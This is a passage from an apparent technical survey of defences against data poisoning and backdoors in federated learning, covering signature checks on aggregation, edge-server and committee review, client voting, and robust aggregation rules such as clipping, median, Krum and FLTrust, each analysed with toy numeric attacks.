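A proof of training gives much the same assurance as attested training, but opening the processor wouldn't help an attacker forge the proof. Like attestation, it can't show that the data are accurate, so a client that labels Southwest planes as trucks can still produce a valid proof.

### Checking the server's sum

Bottoni and colleagues let clients detect a server that ignores their updates and returns its own model. Their method uses homomorphic authenticators, which are signatures that the server can add together. A trusted party first generates the public settings and can then go offline. Each client creates a secret signing key and publishes a matching key for checking its signatures.

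In each round, each client signs its true update and sends the signature with the masked update. The server adds up the masked updates and the signatures, then returns both totals. Every client can check that the combined signature matches the combined update. In the ordinary toy round, the honest total is (10, 5). To return (−10, 5) instead, the server would need a valid signature for that total, which it couldn't make without a client's secret key.

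The check uses far fewer resources than proofs about the updates. On a machine with 32 virtual processors, signing took 2.8 seconds per client and verification took about 10 milliseconds for a million parameters. Combining signatures from 1,000 clients on the server took 15 milliseconds. Each client sent 2.8 KB of signatures regardless of model size, up to ten million parameters. These figures exclude secure aggregation itself.

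The cryptography also requires rounded numbers. Rounding to four decimal places preserved accuracy, but rounding to two reduced accuracy on CIFAR from 79% to 10%, no better than guessing.

The signatures show that the server added the updates correctly, but not that clients sent honest updates. They also work only for sums, so the server can't switch to a robust rule such as the median. The protocol, as described, doesn't make clients prove that their signatures match their masked updates. One malicious client could therefore sign different numbers from those it sent, and every other client would reject the round and suspect the server.

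A server that controls even one registered client can get around the check. In the toy round, it could have client 10 sign (−19, 0.5), which would give the total of (−10, 5) a valid signature. Size proofs would limit this collusion if the other clients checked them too. Anyone can verify the proofs in RoFL, but verifying one takes about 20 seconds for 262,000 parameters, so checking even nine other clients would take about three minutes every round.

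## Review by edge servers and by other participants

Cryptography can prove that an update is small or that the server added the updates correctly, but not that the resulting model behaves well. Checking the model's behavior requires running it on examples. An edge server can test the updates from its own group of clients before passing them on. Clients can test each new global model on their private data and vote on whether to keep it, or a committee of participants can review updates before the server combines them. Any of these reviewers may be dishonest or may lack the examples that would reveal an attack.

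### Testing a group's updates at the edge server

*Edge-Assisted Label-Flipping Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2024), from King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals, describes a test for label flipping, in which a client trains on deliberately mislabelled examples. The test compares the recall of each client's model with that of the edge model, which combines the models of the whole group. Recall is the share of a category's examples that a model recognises. If a client has trained on sevens labelled as ones, its model will miss most sevens, while the edge model should still recognise them. The test treats a client as suspect when there is a large gap between the two models' recall for one category.

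The edge server can then discard the client's whole update, which the paper calls Zero Tolerance. Alternatively, it can set only the final-layer changes for the flipped category to zero and keep the rest, which the paper calls Zero Masking. The related conference paper *Decentralized Edge-Based Detection of Label Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) also tried subtracting, clipping or reweighting the suspect part.

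Masking wastes less of an honest client's work after a false alarm, but it leaves most of the update in place. In a digit classifier whose final layer has 512 inputs, each digit has 513 parameters in that layer. Masking the sevens removes the changes to the 513 parameters for seven, but keeps any changes the mislabelled sevens caused in the earlier layers, which may hold over a million parameters.

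The test could also flag honest clients. If a client has no sevens, local training may lower its model's recall for sevens much as an attack does. *Edge-Based Detection of Label Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning Using Explainable AI* (2025) instead compares heatmaps that show which parts of an image most influenced a model's decision. The edge server clusters the clients' heatmaps for each category and looks for outliers.

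*Edge-Assisted Detection and Mitigation of Label-Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning Systems* (Alotaibi, 2025) adds a trust score based on each client's past behaviour, so that an attacker can't escape detection by alternating good rounds with bad ones. The score only works if clients keep the same identity and return often, which hospitals and fixed sensors do but Gboard's phones don't.

Alotaibi tested the framework on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The abstract of the 2024 journal paper claims that detection on edge servers beats cloud-based methods on latency, resource use and accuracy, and that it works for varying numbers of malicious clients without knowing in advance how many there are. The abstract doesn't give the proportion of malicious clients or any scores, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

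*SHFL* (Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed results for a simpler edge test. The edge server measures the distance between each client's model and the current global model. This distance is the length of the client's update, since the client started from that global model. The edge server drops the clients with the longest updates, removing as many as it expects to be attackers, and picks at random from the rest. The central server then gives less weight to groups whose combined model has moved a long way.

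The main tests had 100 devices, ten edge servers and up to ten attackers. The attackers trained their models to make more errors. The table gives each method's highest accuracy, in per cent, over 100 rounds with ten attackers and only one category of image on each device. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum ran on a single central server.

| Images and network | Plain averaging, no attack | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | SHFL |
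|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, larger network | 92 | 11 | 10 | 38 | 76 |
| Digits, smaller network | 88 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 78 |
| Clothing | 76 | 10 | 10 | 29 | 70 |
| Photographs | 50 | 11 | 10 | 31 | 49 |

SHFL's lead is large, but the attack favored it because Tavallaie and colleagues scaled the poisoned updates to the length of the whole global model, which is normally much longer than an honest update. In three of these four tests, SHFL did better against ten attackers than against five, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

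A malicious update would pass if it were shorter. Suppose client 10 in the toy round sends (−1.0, 0), which pushes the first parameter backwards. That update has length 1.0, shorter than three of the four honest updates in its group. An edge server configured for one attacker would keep it and drop client 6's honest update, which has length 1.25.

### When the group is a poor reference

SHFL's edge server drops the same number of clients whether or not the group has attackers. In the round with the rare-disease hospital, dropping one client per group would exclude honest client 2 from the first group and the hospital from the second.

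Groups with many attackers cause the opposite problem, because the edge model learns the flipped labels too and the recall test may then flag the honest clients. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the operator splits the clients at random into 20 groups of five, about one group on average will have a malicious majority. Real attackers may be more concentrated, because an edge server usually covers one area and one owner's devices tend to be in the same place.

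*Security of Distributed and Federated Deep Learning Systems*, a thesis on layered training, found that this kind of training recovers well from untargeted attacks but remains vulnerable to backdoors, especially with more levels. Extra levels and heterogeneous data could also hide malicious activity, much as averaging within a group hid client 10 in the toy round.

### A compromised edge server

Besides inventing a group mean, a dishonest edge server can pass its accomplices' updates and drop the honest ones. The central server receives only the group's model, so it can only make a coarse check. In SHFL, it gives each group $i$ a score,

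$$x_i = \frac{D_i}{\min_j D_j}\times\frac{\max_j b_j}{b_i}$$

where $D_i$ is the number of examples the group trained on and $b_i$ is the distance its model has moved. A higher score means more weight.

Suppose the first edge server sends the honest mean (1.0, 0.5) and the second sends a false one, (−3, 0.5). With the paper's settings scaled down to two groups, the second group gets the minimum weight of 5%, and the overall mean is (0.80, 0.50). But if the second edge server also claims to have three times as many examples as the first, its weight rises to 55% and the mean becomes (−1.20, 0.50). Tavallaie and colleagues designed SHFL only for malicious clients, and this example shows why the same check isn't reliable against malicious edge servers.

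*Adaptive Trust Management for Data Poisoning Attacks in MEC-Based FL Infrastructures* (2024) describes a scheme that initially trusts no edge node. The scheme checks each node's data before every training round and checks the node's model before including it in the global model. In *Kick Bad Guys Out! Conditionally Activated Anomaly Detection in Federated Learning* (2023), the server supplies zero-knowledge proofs so that clients can verify the detection step. An edge server could do the same, but the proof would show only that it ran the agreed test, not that the test catches attacks.

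Edge review can reduce the central server's work. Its drawbacks, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues in *Towards Resilient Federated Learning in CyberEdge Networks*, include more communication and the complexity of managing several layers.

### Letting clients vote on the new model

Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) moved the detection of flipped labels to the clients, which reduced the central server's work. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) involves clients because their private data make a better test. Together, the clients hold many kinds of examples that the server may lack, and an attacker can't tune a backdoor against data it has never seen.

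With the settings that Andreina and colleagues chose, a round works as follows:

1. The server combines the updates, draws ten clients at random, and sends each of them the new global model and the last 21 models it accepted.
2. Each client runs the models on its own labelled data. For every category, it counts the examples the model missed and the examples the model wrongly put there.
3. The client works out how these error rates changed from each model to the next. If the latest change is unusual compared with the earlier ones, it votes to reject the new model.
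4. If enough clients vote to reject, the server discards the new model and starts the next round from the previous one.

The clients judge only the global model, so BaFFLe works with secure aggregation. But the server can't tell whose update caused a rejection. Each rejection also discards the honest clients' work for that round, and the attacker may return in a later one.

The number of votes needed for a rejection, $q$, has to be high enough that liars can't block good models and low enough that they can't save bad ones. If $n$ clients vote, $n_M$ of them are malicious, and a share $\rho$ of the honest ones judge correctly, then

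$$n_M + (1-\rho)(n-n_M) \;<\; q \;\le\; \rho\,(n-n_M)$$

With ten voters, two of them malicious, and 90% of the honest voters correct, $q$ must be above 2.8 and no higher than 7.2, so any whole number from three to seven works. If only 60% of the honest voters are correct, $q$ would have to be above 5.2 and no higher than 4.8, which is impossible.

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe against a single malicious client using model replacement. On CIFAR-10, with five votes needed, the clients caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2 to 3% of honest rounds. The server, testing alone on its own data, also caught every attack but rejected 11 to 19% of honest rounds, so the clients' data here reduced false alarms without improving detection. On a set of handwritten characters, the voters caught every attack when they compared past models over a window of 20 rounds, but none when the window was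 ten.

Each CIFAR-10 figure is based on at most 15 attacks. Catching all 15 is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 18%.

Private data helped more against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusted its model until it passed the same test on the attacker's own data. Andreina and colleagues tested three splits of the data between the clients and the server. The server alone missed a third of the attacks in two of the splits, while the clients alone missed 11% in one split and none in the other two. When the server and clients voted together, they missed none.

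Download size is a serious obstacle for phones. A Gboard-sized model is 40 MB, so sending 22 models to each voter takes 880 MB. Hospitals that take part in every round could keep the old models and download only the new one. Voting also has to wait until training stabilizes, because early honest rounds change the error rates so much that voters would reject many of those rounds.

### Why a rare backdoor can win the vote

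None of the voters in these experiments held any of the images the backdoor targeted. They caught the attacks because a sudden backdoor also changed the error rates for ordinary images. A backdoor on rare inputs, such as the Southwest planes, may change those error rates very little.

A voter who has the right pictures will probably be outvoted. Suppose 2% of clients have photographs of Southwest planes. Ten random voters will include at least one of them in about 18% of rounds, but five or more in less than one round in a million. A quorum of five stops a few liars from blocking training, but it also overrules the one honest client who can see the backdoor. The rare-disease hospital would be in the same position if the model got worse for its patients. An operator could investigate any persistent objection, even when the vote goes the other way.

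BaFFLe may also be weak against an attacker who adds a backdoor in small steps. Voters compare the new model with recently accepted ones, so each step could look normal, and every accepted step would become part of the baseline for the next.

### Committees and blockchain records

A committee can reject a single update without discarding the whole round. In *FedReview*, the server appoints random clients as reviewers. Each reviewer tests the other clients' updates on its own data and ranks them. The server combines the rankings by majority vote and removes the updates ranked worst. Because reviewers see other clients' individual updates, a dishonest reviewer could try to recover training examples from them.

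Other designs record the decisions on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries are chained together with hashes, like the history in Takagi and Hasegawa's design. *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) divides the clients into separate pools, each with its own coordinator. In each round, all the pools train from the latest model on the chain, and each coordinator combines its pool's updates into a candidate model. The network scores the candidates on validation data, adds the best one to the chain as the next global model, and discards the others.

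Separate pools limit an attacker's reach. If 75 clients train in five pools of 15 and 10% of all clients are malicious, at least one pool has no attackers in about 68% of rounds. For the other rounds, coordinators can use a robust rule such as Krum inside each pool, but Krum lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. On CIFAR-10, the system reached 96% with plain averaging in the pools and about 84% with Krum.

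The selection step works well against attacks that lower accuracy, because a damaged candidate scores badly. Backdoors are harder to exclude because a backdoored model can be as accurate as the others on ordinary images. If the validation set is public, as in the design that García-Márquez and colleagues build on, an attacker can train on it to score even better. If one of the five candidates in each round has a backdoor and all five are equally likely to win, there is an 89% chance that a backdoored model wins at least once in ten rounds. When it wins, the other pools' models do not dilute the backdoor. The attacker also needs a smaller update, since replacing the model of a 15-client pool requires multiplying the update by 15 instead of 75.

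Winner-takes-all selection can also lose rare knowledge. If the validation set has no cases of the rare disease, the hospital's pool scores no higher for having learned to recognise it.

The ledger protects the record of which models the network accepted and in what order. After a bad release, investigators could use it to find the last good model, provided somebody had kept a copy. But the ledger doesn't improve the decisions it records. If a dishonest committee approves client 10's update of (−19, 0.5), the blockchain will preserve that approval like any other. García-Márquez and colleagues mention a design that rewards and penalises participants according to peer votes, but if the majority decides which votes were wrong, a dishonest majority can penalise the honest reviewers.

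### The odds of a captured committee

Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the system draws a new committee of five at random each round. The chance that at least three members are malicious is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\frac{\binom{20}{j}\binom{80}{5-j}}{\binom{100}{5}} \approx 5.3\%$$

Each term is the number of committees with exactly $j$ malicious members divided by the number of possible committees. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one malicious majority is $1-(1-0.053)^{100}$, or about 99.6%. If the attacker uses model replacement, one round with a malicious majority may be enough for the attack to succeed.

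A larger committee makes capture less likely. Requiring more votes to accept an update does too, but it also makes it easier for malicious members to block honest updates. The next table shows both effects for the same 100 clients.

| Committee size | Votes needed to accept | Attackers can force acceptance, per round | In at least one of 100 rounds | Attackers can block acceptance, per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
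| 5 | 3 | 5.3% | 99.6% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.54% | 42% | 26% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.02% | 2% | 68% |
| 9 | 5 | 1.5% | 77% | 1.5% |
| 21 | 11 | 0.015% | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 21 | 14 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 2.5% |

Requiring a unanimous vote of five makes forced acceptance rare, but attackers could block two out of three rounds. A committee of 21 with a two-thirds rule avoids both problems fairly well, but it needs more than four times as many reviews, and many groups of institutions could not supply 21 reviewers.

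These figures assume that honest members always vote correctly. If each independently misjudges one bad update in ten, a committee of five with a simple majority accepts a bad update about 13% of the time instead of 5.3%. Members who all lack the same rare examples will make the same mistake, so adding more of them won't help.

Committee capture is much less of a concern when the participants are phones. If 0.1% of a large population is malicious, a committee of five has about a one in 100 million chance per round of having a malicious majority.

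The calculation also assumes that the reviewers are drawn fairly. A server that chooses them can fill the committee with its own fake clients, whatever share of the population is malicious. The choice has to be made by something the server can't control, such as the enclave that picks the auditors in Takagi and Hasegawa's design.

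## How the central server filters and combines updates

A central server that can read every update can reject one like (−19, 0.5) without a committee. It can replace the mean with a calculation that limits how far any one client can move the result. Most of these calculations compare individual updates, so they don't work under ordinary secure aggregation, which gives the server only their sum.

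### Why a weighted average fails

Plain averaging let client 10 send the toy model wherever it liked. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that every fixed weighted sum has the same weakness. If the server gives each client $k$ a weight $\lambda_k$ that isn't zero, an attacker who knows the other updates can produce any result $U$ by sending

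$$\Delta_{10} = \frac{1}{\lambda_{10}}\Big(U - \sum_{k=1}^{9}\lambda_k\,\Delta_k\Big)$$

Reducing client 10's weight doesn't help. If the server gives it 0.01 and each of the others 0.11, the attacker sends (−199, 0.5) instead of (−19, 0.5), and the result is still (−1.0, 0.5). A weight of zero would work, but the server would already have to know which client was malicious.

The server could instead keep only the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This stops a single attacker, but Blanchard and colleagues showed that two attackers working together can defeat it. Suppose client 9 sends (−99, 0.5) and client 10 sends (−10.1, 0.49). Client 9's update pulls the average of all ten updates far from the honest ones, and client 10's update is exactly at that average. The average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the ten updates, so the server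 picks client 10's update.

### Limiting the length of each update

Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a limit $C$ and keeps its direction:

$$\text{clip}(\Delta_k) = \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{C}{\|\Delta_k\|}\Big)$$

With a length limit of 1.5, the attacker's update of (−19, 0.5) becomes about (−1.50, 0.04). The nine honest updates are all shorter than 1.5 and don't change, so the mean is about (0.75, 0.45).

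Clipping limits the damage even without an honest majority. If a share $p$ of clients is malicious, together they add at most $pC$ to the mean. With $C = 1.5$, that is 0.15 if one hospital in ten is malicious and 0.0015 if 0.1% of phones are. Clipping depends on the operator choosing a sensible limit. A low limit shortens honest updates, and a limit that was tight early in training becomes loose later if honest updates shrink as the model converges. Clipping also doesn't stop an attacker from pushing in the same direction every round, which was enough to plant the Southwest-plane backdoor in Lycklama and colleagues' tests.

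Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, recommend a variant called centred clipping. The server starts from a guess $v$ of the honest mean, such as the previous round's result, and clips each update's distance from that guess to a radius $r$:

$$v + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(\Delta_k - v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{r}{\|\Delta_k - v\|}\Big)$$

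Here $m$ is the number of clients in the round. If the guess is (1.0, 0.5) and the radius is 0.5, the attacker's update of (−19, 0.5) moves the result only to (0.95, 0.50). The rare-disease hospital's update of (−0.2, 1.4) lies 1.5 from the guess, so clipping keeps a third of the difference and the result is (0.96, 0.53). Plain norm clipping is the same calculation with a guess of zero. The right radius is hard to set because it depends on how much honest clients differ, which changes during training. Karimireddy and colleagues leave setting it automatically as an open problem.

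### Medians, trimmed means and Krum

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter separately. In the round where the attacker sends (−19, 0.5), the sorted values for the first parameter are −19, three of 0.9, three of 1.0 and three of 1.1. The fifth and sixth of these ten values are both 1.0, and the same procedure gives 0.5 for the second parameter, so the median is (1.0, 0.5). It would be the same if the attacker had sent −19 million instead of −19.

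The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. The server sorts the $m$ values, drops the $b$ lowest and the $b$ highest, and averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{m-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{m-b} x_{(i)}$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. Dropping one value at each end removes −19, along with an honest 1.1, and gives (0.99, 0.50). Both rules assume that most clients are honest, and the trimmed mean also needs $b$ to be at least the number of attackers.

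Krum compares whole updates. If the server expects up to $f$ attackers, it gives each client a score equal to the total squared distance to its $m-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and keeps the update with the lowest score:

$$s(k) = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{nearest}(k)}\|\Delta_k-\Delta_j\|^2$$

Because distant updates don't count towards a score, two attackers can no longer get a malicious update selected by pulling the average away from the honest updates. With ten clients and one expected attacker, each score covers an update's seven nearest neighbours. Client 1 scores 0.10 and the attacker about 2,800, so the server keeps client 1's update, (1.0, 0.5).

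Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires more than $2f+2$ clients to tolerate $f$ attackers, so ten clients can include at most three. It also assumes that the honest updates are independent samples from one distribution and don't vary too much. With one attacker among ten clients, the honest updates' typical distance from the true gradient (the direction in which the model's error changes fastest) must be less than about 21% of that gradient's length. In the toy round it is about 10%.

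Multi-Krum wastes less of the honest clients' work than Krum. Averaging the nine lowest-scoring updates in this round would give exactly the honest mean. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a slight change to the scores that lets the method tolerate any minority of attackers, such as up to four attackers among ten clients. Both versions compare the updates from every pair of clients. A Gboard round of 6,500 phones would require about 21 million comparisons, each across ten million parameters.

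### When honest updates disagree

All these rules seem to work well when nine clients send similar updates and the tenth sends −19. Now suppose the honest clients send much more varied values for the first parameter, though their mean update is still (1.0, 0.5), and client 10 copies client 9's update.

| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
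| First parameter | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Second parameter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The next table compares the results with those from the earlier round.

| Rule | Similar honest clients, attacker sends (−19, 0.5) | Varied honest clients, attacker copies client 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (−1.00, 0.50) | (0.88, 0.51) |
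| Norm clipping at 1.5 | (0.75, 0.45) | (0.74, 0.48) |
| Median | (1.00, 0.50) | (0.85, 0.50) |
| Trimmed mean | (0.99, 0.50) | (0.85, 0.51) |
| Krum | (1.00, 0.50) | (0.70, 0.60) |

With varied clients, the plain mean is closest to the honest mean. Clipping does badly because it shortens the three honest updates that are longer than 1.5. Krum's guarantee no longer applies because the honest updates' typical distance from their mean is now about 70% of the mean's length. No filter could remove client 10 without also removing client 9, because their updates are identical.

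Karimireddy and colleagues call this a mimic attack. They tested it on handwritten digits with 25 clients, five of them malicious. Every rule kept accuracy above 90% when the clients' data were alike. When the data differed, plain averaging still reached 92.7% and centred clipping 91.5%, but accuracy fell to 78.9% with the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates), 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum.

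Some aggregation rules discard updates from a minority of honest clients even when nobody attacks. Suppose six honest clients send +1 and five send −1. The mean is 0.09, but the median and Krum both return +1, ignoring the five. Karimireddy and colleagues showed the same effect with 20 honest clients and a dataset of digits in which each digit was rarer than the one before. Plain averaging and centred clipping both reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Krum, 82.6% for the geometric median and 80.4% for the median. The last three scores overstate how well those models worked, because the models had learned only the two or three most common digits.

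### The error that no rule can remove

The server can't distinguish whether client 10's update, (−0.2, 1.4), comes from the rare-disease hospital or an attacker, so it has to produce the same output in both cases. The correct output is (0.88, 0.59) if client 10 is the hospital and (1.0, 0.5) if it is an attacker. These are 0.15 apart, so any output will be at least 0.075 from the correct one in at least one of the two cases.

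Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of clients that may be malicious, and let $\zeta^2$ limit how much honest clients disagree, measured as the average squared distance between one client's gradient and the honest average, $\nabla f$. For any training method, there is some group of clients within these limits for which the final model $\hat w$ satisfies

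$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(\hat w)\|^2 \;\ge\; c\,\delta\,\zeta^2$$

for some positive constant $c$. At the best model for the honest clients the gradient is zero, so the method stops short of it. Doubling the clients' disagreement doubles this minimum gradient, while doubling the attackers' share raises it by about 41%. More rounds don't help. The theorem describes the worst case, though, and assumes that the server learns only from the clients. A server with clean data of its own has extra information.

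*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar limit for a single round. If $f$ of the $m$ clients are attackers, no rule can guarantee a squared error below $f/(m-2f)$ times the variance of the honest updates (their average squared distance from their mean). With ten clients, that factor is 0.125 for one attacker and 2 for four.

They also worked out how close each rule comes to the limit. If a rule's squared error never exceeds $\kappa$ times the honest variance, then after $T$ rounds

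$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(\hat w)\|^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(w_0)-\mathcal{L}^*)}{T}$$

The left side contains the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}$, the honest clients' average error. $G^2$ bounds the disagreement among these clients, as $\zeta^2$ did above, $L$ limits how sharply the gradient can change, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}(w_0)-\mathcal{L}^*$ is the removable error at the start of training. The last term vanishes as training continues, but $4\kappa G^2$ remains. For the trimmed mean, $\kappa$ shrinks as the share of attackers falls and matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. For the median, the geometric median and Krum, $\kappa$ doesn't approach zero however few attackers there are.

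The guarantee assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious and that every honest client sends one exact gradient computed on all its data. In federated averaging, a phone sends the net effect of many training steps on varying batches of examples, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply. It also doesn't cover backdoors.

The lower bound has an exception when one model can fit every honest client's data at once, which a large enough model may be able to do. All the honest gradients then approach zero together, so the honest clients increasingly agree as training continues and an attacker becomes easier to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the best model in this case if the attackers' share is small enough, and they argue that large neural networks can typically fit all the honest data. This would be impossible if two hospitals gave different diagnoses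 to identical scans, because no model could fit both.

*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) argues that a fixed limit on disagreement describes too few real problems. In ordinary least-squares regression, for instance, the clients' gradients can grow further and further apart as the model moves away from the solution. The paper therefore lets the permitted disagreement grow with the size of the average gradient:

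$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_i - \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal H}\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of honest clients and $B$ controls how fast the disagreement may grow. The results under this broader assumption explain some successful training runs that the older theory could not explain.

### Bucketing and mixing

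The server can make updates more alike before it applies a robust aggregation rule. In bucketing, proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues, the server randomly groups the clients, averages the updates in each group, and applies the rule to the averages. Groups of $s$ clients cut the variance between honest groups by a factor of $s$, but can also multiply the share of malicious inputs by $s$. If ten clients are paired, one attacker corrupts one of the five averages, which raises the malicious share from 10% to 20%.

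Bucketing with pairs recovered much of the accuracy that the robust rules had lost on unusual honest clients. In the test with rare digits and no attackers, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% for the median rule and from 82.6% to 97.3% for the geometric median. Under the mimic attack, Krum's accuracy improved from 37.3% to 53.2%, which is still poor.

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing depends on a favourable shuffle. If the server pairs up updates from 17 clients, four of them attackers, the attackers can corrupt four of the nine groups. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the $m-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. In the toy round with (−19, 0.5), every honest update becomes (1.0, 0.5), because its nine closest updates are the nine honest ones.

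They tested both methods on digits with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very uneven data. The table gives each rule's percentage accuracy under the worst of five attacks. Training without attackers reached 98.0% accuracy.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
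| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing clearly raises the worst case, but the best combination still loses 19 points. The figures are also the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, and an operator without a reliable test set might not be able to identify that point. Bucketing made three of the four rules less accurate against the attack of Baruch and colleagues, and the geometric median fell from 92.0% to 39.8%.

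The theory supports mixing mainly when attackers are rare. Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{m-f}\,(\kappa+1)$$

With one attacker in 100 clients, a coefficient of 1 falls to about 0.16. With one attacker in ten clients, the formula gives 1.8, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement. The experiments still found an improvement with almost a quarter of clients malicious.

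In both groups' tests, each client also sent a running average of its recent gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest one. This reduces the noise from different batches of examples and makes malicious updates harder to disguise, but it doesn't remove lasting differences caused by clients having different data. It suits hospitals that take part in every round much better than phones that may take part only twice.

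### Comparing updates with a trusted reference

A server with some clean data can train on it and use the result to judge the clients. FLTrust, a method that several later papers use as a baseline, compares the direction of each update with that of the server's own update, $\Delta_s$. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, and gives negative values a score of zero:

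$$\text{score}_k = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k\cdot\Delta_s}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|\Delta_s\|}\Big)$$

The server then weights each client by its score. If the server's own update is (1.0, 0.5), the attacker's update of (−19, 0.5) has a similarity score of −0.88 and gets no weight. The nine honest updates from the original round all score above 0.99. The rare-disease hospital scores 0.32, so the server keeps its update but gives it about a third of an ordinary client's weight.

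FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, but it assumes that the clean data resemble the clients' data. A score based on direction also needs a limit on length, because an attacker could otherwise send a huge update in roughly the right direction. The score can't catch an attacker whose updates stay close to those of honest clients. The shifted update from Baruch and colleagues' attack, (0.92, 0.42), also scores above 0.99.

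Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, extended the idea to attacks on fairness. Their attackers reduce accuracy and also swap the recorded race or gender in their training data, so that the model treats the groups differently. The GuardFed server holds 1% of the original training data and uses it to generate a further 4% of synthetic records. It trains a reference model on these data and gives each client a trust score:

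$$\text{trust}_k = \text{score}_k \cdot e^{-\tau F_k}$$

Here $F_k$ is the difference between the two groups in the share of actual positive cases that the client's model identifies, and $\tau$ sets how heavily the server penalises that difference. The server averages the updates whose trust exceeds a threshold and discards the rest.

Li and colleagues tested GuardFed on records used to predict reoffending, with 20% of clients malicious and data spread unevenly among clients. When every attacker targeted both accuracy and fairness, plain averaging fell from 65.5% accuracy to 52.0%, while GuardFed reached 65.8%. The median did almost as well, at 65.6%. GuardFed's main advantage was fairness, with a gap of 0.04 between racial groups, compared with 0.23 for the median.

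The data in this test were less uneven than the label "highly non-IID" suggests. The setting was 5 on the scale that Allouah and colleagues used, where smaller numbers mean more uneven data. They described 10 as low unevenness, 1 as moderate and 0.1 as extreme.

GuardFed's averaging rule also doesn't limit the length of an update. In the toy round, an attacker could send (100, 50), which points in the reference direction and scores 1. The resulting model might be useless, but if it gives everyone the same answer, its fairness gap is zero, so the attacker could pass with full trust. With nine honest clients, the mean would be (10.9, 5.45). Clipping each update's length before averaging would fix this.

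### Testing each model and paying for good ones

The server can also use clean data to test each client's model directly. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) attaches a payment to this test. The server runs each model on 200 private examples and measures its loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct answers. If the loss is below 2.5, the server includes the model in the average and pays the client 10 units. Otherwise the client gets nothing. Training costs a client 2 units, so an accepted client gains 8 and a rejected one loses 2.

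The test of the scheme used 100 clients and uneven data. The attackers labelled every image as the next category, so a seven became an eight. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Images and malicious share | Plain averaging | Krum | Testing and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 30% | 95.3 | 85.3 | 97.0 |
| Digits, 50% | 43.5 | 81.6 | 96.7 |
| Clothing, 30% | 80.7 | 73.7 | 81.9 |
| Clothing, 50% | 35.4 | 0.3 | 80.7 |

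Krum's 0.3% accuracy on clothing is far below the 10% expected from guessing. The most likely explanation is that Krum chose an attacker's model, which had learned to always answer with the category after the correct one. Krum's guarantee doesn't cover rounds in which half the clients are malicious, so this result is weak evidence of how it performs within its limits.

The test is weaker than these results suggest, because label flipping was the only attack tried and it causes obvious errors. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a model that gives all ten categories equal probability has a loss of about 2.30 and passes. A client could also skip training and return the model it received. The client would pass whenever that model passed, and would gain 10 units, compared with 8 for a client that trained honestly. A lower threshold that followed the current model's loss would help, but it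 would also reject more honest clients with unusual data.

A backdoored model can also pass. Payment deters only attackers who care about it, and a company trying to spoil a rival's model would care little about losing 10 units.

Some honest clients evidently failed even this lenient test. Honest clients gained an average of between 7.56 and 7.79 units instead of 8, which implies that the server rejected about 2 to 4% of their models. The loss would be small if the failures were spread evenly, but if the same few clients failed in every round, the global model would have learned nothing from them.

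### Clustering updates

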